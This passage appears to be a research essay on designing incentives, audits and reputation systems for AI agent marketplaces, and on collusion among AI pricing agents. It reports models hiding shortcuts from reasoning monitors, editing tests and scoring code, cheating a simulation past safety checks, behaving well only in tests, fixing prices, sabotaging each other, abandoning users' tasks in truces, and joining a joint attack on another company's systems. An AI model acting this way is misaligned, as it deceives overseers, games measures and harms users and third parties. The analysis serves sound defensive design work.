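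Software makes hiding cheaper, because an owner that has found a trick can reuse it in every trade. If m falls to zero, the fine must be 20, and honest agents lose everything they gained by cooperating. If hiding is perfect, so that the platform fines a hidden defector no more often than an honest agent, no fine deters defection unless m is at least g. If hiding pushes p′ below q, a larger fine makes hidden defection more attractive, because it raises the expected penalty for honest agents more than for hidden defectors.

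Hiding is one of several ways to defeat a measure, and each weakens a different part of the condition.

| What the agent does | Effect on the condition |
|---|---|
| Hides careless work | Lowers p to p′ |
| Skimps on something nobody measures | Makes p equal to q for that part of the work |
| Changes the score or the records behind it | Breaks the link between conduct and verdicts |
| Accuses rivals falsely | Raises q for honest agents |
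| Returns under a new name, or controls several raters | Avoids paying F, or makes one owner's reports count many times |
| Behaves well only in tests | Makes p high in tests and low elsewhere |

### Concealment that training can teach

An agent can conceal its behavior without planning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well on a task without doing it properly) to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

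Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with their signs, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

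In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. A model loses almost nothing by leaving out a sentence, so m was close to zero.

This case involved a single model with no partner to exploit. But a platform that fined agents for what they write in their logs could create the same pressure if owners then trained or selected agents by their earnings.

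### Good scores for partial work

An agent can skip work without hiding anything if the platform measures only part of what it does. Suppose careful work means delivering on time and checking the figures, and each half costs an agent 0.5 and is worth 1 to its partner. The platform can observe only lateness, which it fines by more than 0.5. Both agents then deliver on time and skip the checking, so each gets 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The platform records perfect compliance, but the agents get only half the possible gain from cooperation.

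Huang and colleagues' selfish agents behaved similarly when enforced contracts stopped open defection but couldn't cover effort. In this example, the partial measure still leaves both agents better off than mutual defection. It could leave them worse off if they used to check their figures out of goodwill and now rush to avoid the fine for lateness.

### Scores that agents can change

Agents that write and run code may be able to change the score itself. NIST, the US standards agency, described several cases in late 2025. The evaluation group METR observed models modifying the tests or scoring code that would grade them. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and blocking the site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15 percent. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models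 cheated on these in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. This definition is sensible when payments depend on the score, because a corrupted score misdirects the money either way. A corrupted score also puts agents that follow the intended rules at a disadvantage in any ranking.

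*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a recent report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Even if newer models are better behaved, a market also has to withstand owners who ask their agents to cheat.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) tested what happens when someone asks a model to game the measurement. In the main experiments, which included no such request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to control ten agents in simulated social dilemmas. In one, Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents give up reward to clean a river. After each attempt, the models saw either the average reward alone or that reward plus social measures such as efficiency, equality and sustainability.

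In Cleanup, the extra social measures raised the efficiency of Gemini's programs from 1.79 to 2.75. Gallego argues that low reward can result from either too few cleaners or too many, and that the social measures distinguish the two. Too few cleaners lower sustainability, while too many lower equality, because the cleaners do the work and the others collect the apples. The prompts told the models to maximise reward and presented the social measures only as information. Gallego found no evidence of cheating in these runs.

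Gallego then prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat. The model wrote programs that altered the simulation instead of playing by its rules, and all of them passed the automatic safety checks. An agent that ran one of these programs earned up to 59 times its normal reward among simple opponents and up to 9.6 times among stronger ones. Some of the programs also benefited the other agents, so the social measures improved too. One program reached an efficiency of 5.99, more than twice the average of the best honest method in the same game, so a platform that ranked agents by these measures would have ranked it first.

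The honest runs used different models from the attack, so they don't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 would have cheated without the prompt. Together, the honest runs and the attack show that the same measures can guide agents well and still fail as a safeguard. Gallego suggests giving programs read-only access to the simulation and running them in isolation, but notes that the broad access that makes cheating possible also helps them coordinate.

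### Ratings from customers who may not exist

Platforms often leave measurement to customers, whose ratings may be false. ERC-8004 is a public standard for registries in which AI agents record their identities and rate each other. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every record up to mid-May, covering more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file and at least one live service.

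An agent's owner can't rate it directly but can do so through a new wallet. The registries also set no common scale. Some ratings run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, and some entries record revenue in dollars. If an agent has n ratings with an average of r, a single new rating of

(n + 1) × t − n × r

moves its average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but five or fewer perfect ratings would still be enough to lift between 68 and 88 percent of agents, depending on the blockchain, above an average of 90.

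| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ratings with no declared evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Ratings from reviewers flagged as coordinated | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first funds from the same source. This doesn't prove collusion, because unrelated reviewers can share a source. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent customers.

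False ratings can hurt rivals as well as help friends. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings raised the median score by 11.0 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. When Ye and Steinhardt's simulated agents filed false reports, checking each report before acting on it helped. But checking requires evidence that could refute a false report. In Ng and Shen's marketplace, cheats made accusations about the motives behind real trades, which no record of the trade could refute.

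Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale, a limit on how much each reviewer can contribute, and a median or trimmed average instead of a plain average. They also recommend making scores depend on the number of distinct reviewers with evidence of a real interaction. A limit per reviewer is clearly useful, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median is harder to move than an average, but it fails once about half of the ratings are false. If the flags are even roughly right, far more than half of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base are false. Evidence of payment would help more, although an owner could still pay itself by moving money between its own wallets. The platform can make that expensive by charging a commission on each trade.

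### What a new name should cost

Reputation deters defection only if an agent can't easily abandon a bad record. If partners in the running example trust every newcomer and the continuation probability is 0.8, an agent that defects in each round and then returns under a new name gets 3 every time. Its expected total is 15, compared with 10 for an agent that always cooperates.

If a new name costs c, an agent that defects once and then cooperates under a new name expects 3 + 0.8 × (10 − c), which is no more than 10 if c is at least 1.25. In general, c must be at least g ÷ δ.

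One way to impose that penalty is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, a convention studied in Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In the running example, a newcomer could cooperate in its first round while its partner defects. It would get 0 instead of 2, so an agent that takes a new name would lose 2, which is enough. But honest newcomers would also lose 2, and expect 8 over their lifetime instead of 10.

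In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1998), an earlier version of their paper, Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than the one with dues. Their proof covers large populations of randomly matched players who can change their names, have finite lives and occasionally make mistakes.

An entry fee lets partners trust newcomers immediately, but keeps out agents that expect to gain little. An agent that will trade only once gains 1 from cooperation, so it wouldn't pay a fee of 1.25. Friedman and Resnick also describe a way to use standard encryption to issue free names that nobody can replace. For AI agents, such names would have to belong to owners, since an owner can make unlimited copies of an agent. Someone must then verify that two owners are really different.

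*AgentValve* (2026) limits what fake identities can gain instead of trying to identify them. Honest agents cap the trust they extend to others. An attacker can create any number of identities that vouch for one another, but this doesn't increase the total trust that honest agents extend to the group. If that total is 5 units, a thousand fake identities share those 5. The protection depends on honest agents choosing their limits well, and a newcomer that no honest agent knows may get no credit at all, which is a form of dues.

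### Audits and agents that recognise tests

Instead of relying on a weak check of every trade, a platform can check a few trades thoroughly. Suppose that an audit always detects careless work, however well the agent has hidden it, and never convicts an honest agent. If the platform audits a share a of trades and fines each defector it finds A, defection is unprofitable when

a × A ≥ g.

In the running example, auditing one trade in ten with a fine of 10 is enough. If an audit costs 2, the platform spends an average of 0.2 per trade to check one agent's work, and honest agents lose nothing if the audits make no mistakes. Even if 1 percent of audits of honest agents led to a wrongful fine, those agents would lose only about 0.01 per trade on average, compared with 0.7 under the fine of 14. As with any large fine, agents would need to leave a deposit.

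An audit works less well if agents can tell when they are being audited. The Cooperative AI Foundation's proposal for measuring agent properties cites several studies in which language models changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. According to the proposal, the risk is especially serious in simulations that differ greatly from the settings where agents work. The same problem affects a platform that audits sellers by posing as a customer. If an agent recognises half of these test purchases and works carefully only on those, the fine must double to 20, and no fine is large enough if it recognises all of them.

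The platform can keep agents from recognising a test by waiting until they have delivered before choosing which trades to audit. Each agent then has to decide how carefully to work before anyone knows whether the platform will check. This requires evidence that lasts until the audit. An auditor can rerun a data firm's calculations a week later, but may be unable to reconstruct what an agent promised in an unrecorded conversation.

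If audits deter all defection, the platform finds no violations and can save the 2 units that each audit costs by quietly stopping. Agents that noticed would start to defect again. The platform therefore needs to commit to an audit rate in a way that agents can verify, for example by letting an outside party draw the trades to audit.

### Checking reports against other reports

If no auditor can establish the truth, a platform can still reward reports that agree with other reports. Economists call this peer prediction. Suppose half of all data agents are careful and half are careless. A customer sees good results 80 percent of the time from a careful agent and 20 percent from a careless one. Two customers of the same agent then see the same result with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the platform pays one customer 1 unit for matching the other's honest report, telling the truth earns 0.68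 on average and lying earns 0.32.

Customers can game this scheme by all reporting good results every time, because their reports then always match and each customer earns 1. The platform can correct this by subtracting 1 unit if a customer's report also matches a report about an unrelated agent. Honest reports about unrelated agents match half the time, so an honest customer earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average. Customers who always report good results now earn 1 − 1 = 0.

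The payments must also outweigh any private reason to lie. A customer that saw good results but reports bad ones expects a payment of 0.32 − 0.5 = −0.18, which is 0.36 less than it would expect for an honest report. If falsely accusing a rival is worth 1 unit to the customer, the platform has to multiply all payments by at least 1 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 2.8. It then pays an average of 0.5 for each honest report.

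Even with the correction, peer prediction fails against organised groups. Two customers can agree on a list that labels half the data agents good and half bad, regardless of how well the agents perform. Their reports always match for the same agent and half the time for unrelated ones, so they earn 0.5 before any scaling, almost three times as much as honest customers. On a registry where most reviewers belong to coordinated groups, peer prediction would pay colluders the most. A platform therefore has to make identities costly and pair reporters unpredictably before using this method.

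### Keeping some measures free of incentives

The Google case suggests that some measures should stay out of training. Dragan and Popa use it to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. If a model gains nothing by changing its reasoning, monitors are more likely to find evidence of shortcuts there.

An owner that trains an agent on profit also trains it on whatever determines the fines, so a platform can't keep its main measure out of training. But the platform can keep a second measure that doesn't affect payments or rankings, such as audits of a small random sample, and compare the two. If recorded defections fall but the audits find as much careless work as before, agents have learned to satisfy the main measure without behaving better. The platform shouldn't publish individual agents' results on the second measure, because owners would then select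 agents that do well on it.

Another option is to prevent defection, which leaves less to measure. Mediators do this, as do platforms that hold goods and money until both sides deliver. However, an agent can then profit by attacking the mechanism itself, as Gallego's cheating programs did when they altered the simulation meant to constrain them, so the platform has to keep its code and records out of the agents' reach. Prevention also can't stop agents from skimping on effort that others can't observe, such as the care that goes into a forecast.

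### When a measure can safely carry payments

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a trustworthy reputation score, and ERC-8004 met none of them. All the ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, no single identity may have much influence, every rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than it brings in. On Base, one rating was typically enough to push an agent's score past a threshold of 90, and the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of that rating.

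For fines, a designer also has to check the concealment condition against the cheapest known way of hiding, counting any that people hired to look have found. The expected loss to honest agents, qF, must stay below what they gain from cooperation, which is 1 in the running example.

Subsidies require stricter control of identities than fines do. An owner that runs both sides of a trade can fake cooperation and collect both agents' subsidies, which total at least 2 units a round in the running example. Under fines, the same pair of agents would earn nothing by faking cooperation.

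A measure that is safe for small trades may be unsafe for large ones. Suppose a trade is ten times as large, so g is 10, but hiding still costs 0.3. The fine must then rise from 14 to (10 − 0.3) ÷ 0.05 = 194, and honest agents lose 9.7 of the 10 units that cooperation earns them. Splitting the work into ten separately checked trades restores the original figures, but only if agents must pay the 0.3 each time they hide. If they can reuse the same trick for free, the platform needs a better check before it allows larger trades.

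## When cooperation between agents harms others

A mechanism that agents can't game may still do harm, because it serves only the agents that take part in it. Suppose the two agents in the running example sell the same product, each sets a high or a low price, and their profits are the example's payoffs. Charging the high price is cooperation, since it helps the other seller, and charging the low price is defection. Each seller that charges the high price leaves the buyers 2 units worse off, because some of them pay more and others go without a product that was worth more to them than it cost to make.

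| | Sellers' profits | Buyers' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the low price | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One undercuts the other | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both charge the high price | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | 0 |

Nothing has changed for the sellers, so every mechanism works as before. A contract under which an undercutter owes its rival 1.5 makes charging the high price the dominant strategy, a mediator can set both prices, and the threat of permanent retaliation keeps prices high if the sellers are likely enough to meet again. The sellers then reach a normalised payoff of 1, the highest possible score, but no other outcome is as bad for everyone taken together.

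Counting the buyers in the formal definition of defection solves only half of this problem. If the plan is for both sellers to charge the high price, a seller that undercuts now raises the total as well as its own profit, so it no longer counts as a defector. But the definition still doesn't cover the cartel, because an agent defects only if it gains. If the plan is for both sellers to charge the low price, a seller that raises its price alone loses 1. The sellers gain only if they raise their prices together, so a platform that checks them one at a time finds no violation.

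Giving the buyers a veto over contracts between sellers would stop a written cartel. The sellers gain 2 from the cartel and the buyers lose 4, so the sellers couldn't pay the buyers enough to consent. But many cartels have no contract to veto.

### How pricing programs learn to collude

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain how simple learning programs can arrive at high prices without any agreement. Their programs use Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each keeps a table that estimates, for every outcome of the last round, how much each action will earn from now on. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate towards

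profit this round + γ × best estimate for the next round,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future profit.

If γ = 0.8, charging the low price forever is worth 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 to each seller, and charging the high price forever is worth 10. Suppose the programs start with estimates that are too optimistic. After a low-price round, the table's estimate is 7 for another low price and 6 for a high price, so both sellers charge the low price. Each such round lowers the first estimate towards its true value of 5. Once it drops below 6, both sellers try the high price.

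After a high-price round, the low price still has the higher estimate in the table, say 9 against 8, so the sellers now alternate between high and low prices. Counted from a low-price round, alternating is worth only (1 + 0.8 × 2) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 7.2, so the estimate of 9 falls towards 7.2. Once it drops below 8, the sellers stop cutting the price. They then earn 2 every round, and the estimate for the high price rises towards 10.

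The programs have learned a strategy called Pavlov, which charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. It punishes an undercutter with one low-price round and then returns to high prices. This deters undercutting if

γ > (undercutter's profit − profit when both are high) ÷ (profit when both are high − profit when both are low).

With the running example's payoffs, the right-hand side is 1, so one round of punishment is never enough and the theorem doesn't apply. If an undercutter earned 2.5 instead of 3, one round would be enough for any γ above one half.

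Bertrand and colleagues prove that the programs also reach Pavlov if they occasionally experiment, and observe similar behaviour in programs that use neural networks. The outcome also depends on the starting values, because always charging the low price is stable too. The main limitation is that both sellers share one table, so they always change strategy in the same round. With separate tables, the first seller to try a high price would probably earn 0 and learn to avoid it. Still, competitors may buy the same pricing software, and Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which pricing algorithms raised margins only where several competitors used them.

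High prices alone don't prove that a cartel would survive a price cut. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained some language-model sellers against a rival that copied their last price and others against a rival that cheated. Both groups earned the same profits when paired with copies of themselves. But only the sellers trained against the cheating rival learned to punish undercutting, and they did so in only four of nine training runs. A regulator therefore needs to test how sellers respond to a price cut, because price records may never show this.

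### Price floors, sabotage and truces

Language models can fix prices without being trained to do so. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without one, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. The matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion, because strong competition also leads sellers to charge equal prices, and Anthropic doesn't say how far these prices were above cost.

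The same researchers saw agents fight when their instructions conflicted. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to lock one another out and shut down one another's programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

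A truce between agents can harm their users. Many of the agents that agreed to a truce cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. Like the buyers in the seller example, those users were harmed by a bargain they had no part in.

### A written ban and an enforced one

The cheapest response to collusion is to forbid it in the prompt. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared such a ban with enforced rules. Two language-model firms decide each round how much to produce of two products, and each product's price falls as the firms make more of it:

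price = α − (total output ÷ β),

where α is the price at zero output and β sets how slowly it falls. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms can't talk, but they can collude by dividing the market, so that each specialises in one product and has it nearly to itself.

The enforced rules are set out in a public graph of the states a firm can be in and the permitted steps between them. A firm in good standing can receive a warning, then fines, then a suspension that halts its production, and it can earn back good standing. A monitoring program uses fixed thresholds to check for signs of collusion, such as synchronised changes in output or one firm's dominance of a product. A second program imposes only penalties that the graph allows, and logs each one. Fines start at 35 percent of a round's profit and rise to 75 and then 100 percent. Every round, both firms read a notice with their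 status and advice on how to regain good standing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their levels in the one-round Nash equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
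| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average grade in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written ban lowered the grade from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

As in the earlier condition for fines, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the extra profit from collusion, but this design makes no allowance for wrongful verdicts. In the seller example, collusion raises a seller's profit from 1 to 2. A 35 percent fine takes 0.7, which is less than the extra profit even if the monitor always catches the cartel. A 75 percent fine is enough if the monitor catches it two thirds of the time, and a 100 percent fine is enough if it does so half the time. The higher steps on the ladder therefore provide most of the deterrence. They didn't deter all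 collusion, since the 90 runs produced 303 warnings and 427 fines, almost five fines per run.

The grades are weaker evidence about the effect on buyers than they seem, because the researchers base them on specialisation and concentration, which the monitor also punishes. A firm can improve on both measures by making more of its second product and less of its first, without lowering prices overall. Total profit fell by 16 percent, but fines account for some of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds, and that they tested only two firms at a time.

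Prohibitions worked better in the pricing game of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where a simple instruction to avoid collusion disrupted it without explaining how to avoid it. Differences between agents also weakened collusion there, though a difference in model size alone did not. In *Institutional AI*, however, firms that ran on different models colluded about as much as identical ones. A platform can't rely on either a written ban or a mix of models without testing it in its own market.

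A fine's effect also depends on how it is calculated. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price that an established cartel settles on. One explanation is that the cartel owes the same sum whatever it charges. In the model, the price does fall if detection is more likely or if damages are a larger multiple of the harm.

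### Collusion that outlasts its reward

A penalty may come too late if agents have already formed a habit. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work on computer code, with 10 points for each correct verdict. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the channel between them was far too small to carry one. Cahyono took 45 pairs that had learned to accept the work without reading the complete log, 15 for each of three models, and changed one condition at a time.

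| Share of episodes in which both agents broke the rule | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained fine of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Fine with a message that names the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

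The fine cancelled the whole reward for a correct acceptance, so a self-interested agent had nothing to gain by breaking the rule. Replacing one of the two agents didn't help for long either. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 with Gemini and all 15 with DeepSeek. Collusion ended at once when Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, which removed its cause.

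Cahyono's experiment suggests that a platform that breaks up a cartel should also clear the agents' records of it. But waiving a rule that nobody can follow is milder than fixing prices, and Cahyono chose pairs that had colluded fairly quickly. Clearing records also conflicts with using long memories and reputations to sustain honest trade.

### Paying the first seller to report

A platform wants sellers to keep their promises to buyers but not any agreements to collude with each other. Competition authorities encourage cartel members to break such agreements by offering leniency, which spares the first member to report the cartel from punishment. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of a European truck cartel. The manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros, while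 the European Commission fined other members a combined 2.93 billion.

Suppose the two sellers charge the high price, their continuation probability is 0.8, and each decides once whether to report. If both stay silent, there is a 10 percent chance that the authority uncovers the cartel, ends it and fines each seller 10. Future high prices are worth an extra 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 to each seller, so mutual silence yields each seller 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6. A report also ends the cartel, but the first seller to report avoids the fine and the other pays it. If both report, each has an even chance of being first.

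| | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 2.6 | −10 |
| **Report, with immunity** | 0 | −5 |
| **Report, with immunity and a bounty of 3** | 3 | −3.5 |

With immunity alone, a seller reports only if it thinks its rival is more than about 34 percent likely to report, so two sellers that trust each other stay silent. Adding a bounty of 3 makes reporting the better choice whatever the rival does. A seller that foresees this expects to gain 1 from a round of high prices and then lose 3.5, so the cartel isn't worth starting.

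Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might alternate between colluding and reporting each other to collect the bounties. In this example, a round of collusion earns the pair an extra 2 and the bounty adds 3, but the fine costs them 10. The scheme becomes profitable if the fined seller can abandon its account without paying, so the platform should pay bounties only out of fines it has collected.

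Rewards also attract false reports. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that whistleblowers leave a deposit, which they lose if their report proves false, and that they stay anonymous so that other agents can't retaliate. Anonymity can't protect a seller with only one accomplice, because the accomplice will know who reported. Some agents also have no agreement to report, such as the Q-learning programs in Bertrand and colleagues' model, whose tables contain only estimates of profit.

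### Protecting the seller that cuts its price

For programs like these, a platform can reward the price cut itself. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule under which the platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others then punish it by cutting theirs. In the running example, a seller that undercuts and faces permanent retaliation expects 3 + 4 = 7, compared with 10 for staying in the cartel. If the guarantee raises its later profits from 1 to 2 a round, it expects 3 + 8 = 11, so undercutting is more profitable. If both sellers anticipate this and charge the low price from the start, the platform pays nothing. The rule is difficult to apply because a rival's price cut could be either punishment or ordinary competition.

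*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) tested a related design. The platform collects temporary commitments from buyers and offers them as a block to sellers willing to supply at a low enough price. A seller that undercuts its rivals therefore keeps some of its customers while the rivals punish it. After retraining under this rule, pricing programs charged 1.565 on average instead of 1.646, which removed about 47 percent of the price increase caused by collusion. The platform can apply the rule without judging anyone's intentions.

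In a large market, one seller that stops colluding may be enough to lower prices. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) proves that if one seller with roughly median profits switches to a no-regret strategy, the equilibrium price falls as the number of sellers grows. Prices can stay higher if the most profitable seller is the one that switches.

### Agents that won't betray each other

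Leniency and protected price cuts both assume that an agent will betray its partners if it benefits from doing so. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident that gives a reason to doubt this. OpenAI agents jointly attacked another company's systems, and some risked failing their own tasks for the "collective", at times under pressure from recruiters. The agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". The sacrifice was often small, because recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left. The agents also shared a goal, so helping the group wasn't purely selfless.

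Even a moderate concern for peers would change the calculations above. Suppose each seller values its rival's payoff half as much as its own. Undercutting raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 2, so keeping the high price is already as good as undercutting, even without a contract or repeated dealings. Reporting a silent rival for a bounty of 3 is now worth 3 − 5 = −2, while joint silence is worth 2.6 + 1.3 = 3.9. The bounty would have to exceed 8.9 to make reporting worthwhile. At that level, two sellers that take turns reporting would gain 2 + 8.9 and lose 10, so the bounty would fund their collusion.

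Making agents prosocial therefore helps only if they also care about outsiders. A seller that gave the buyers the same weight of one half would count one more unit of harm from its high price and choose the low one.

It is unclear why the agents in the METR investigation helped each other. According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three possible causes: the models were trained to be agreeable and so give in to persuasion, they imitate the self-sacrifice in human writing, or their training rewarded group results. A platform could reduce persuasion by restricting messages between agents, but only developers can change what training rewards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another influence, the actions of peers, which one agent cited to justify continuing the attack.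 None of this shows how the agents would have responded to a reward for reporting one another.

### Recording who bears the cost

Information that supports honest trade can also support cartels, partly because everyone sees the same information. Records that help buyers avoid careless sellers also help cartel members spot a seller who undercuts them. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, which they had used to signal to each other. A platform could likewise show delivery records to buyers and give sellers only delayed or aggregated figures about their rivals. But it can't hide current prices from sellers if buyers need to see them, and Anthropic's agents needed only a public price list to match each other's prices.

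Other forms of cooperation between competitors are harmless or useful, such as agreeing on a common data format. Idowu and colleagues call separating these from collusion the boundary problem, and doubt that one threshold can solve it for every market. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each cooperation mechanism, modelled on the documents that AI companies release with new models. The card would list the infrastructure the mechanism needs, its theoretical guarantees, the version the designers tested, its performance and the safety failures they observed. Tewolde also wants evaluations to cover who benefits and who is left worse off, and lists as an open question whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without also helping collusion that harms third parties.

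To be informative, such a card has to report outsiders' payoffs separately. In the seller example, a contract against undercutting would earn a perfect score on a card that covered only the sellers, but including the buyers would show the total falling from 2 to 0. *CoopEval*'s traveler's dilemma needs an entry of this kind, because the two sellers in it cooperate by both naming the highest price. Contracts sharply raised the average score in that game, but the benchmark doesn't count what the higher prices would cost buyers.
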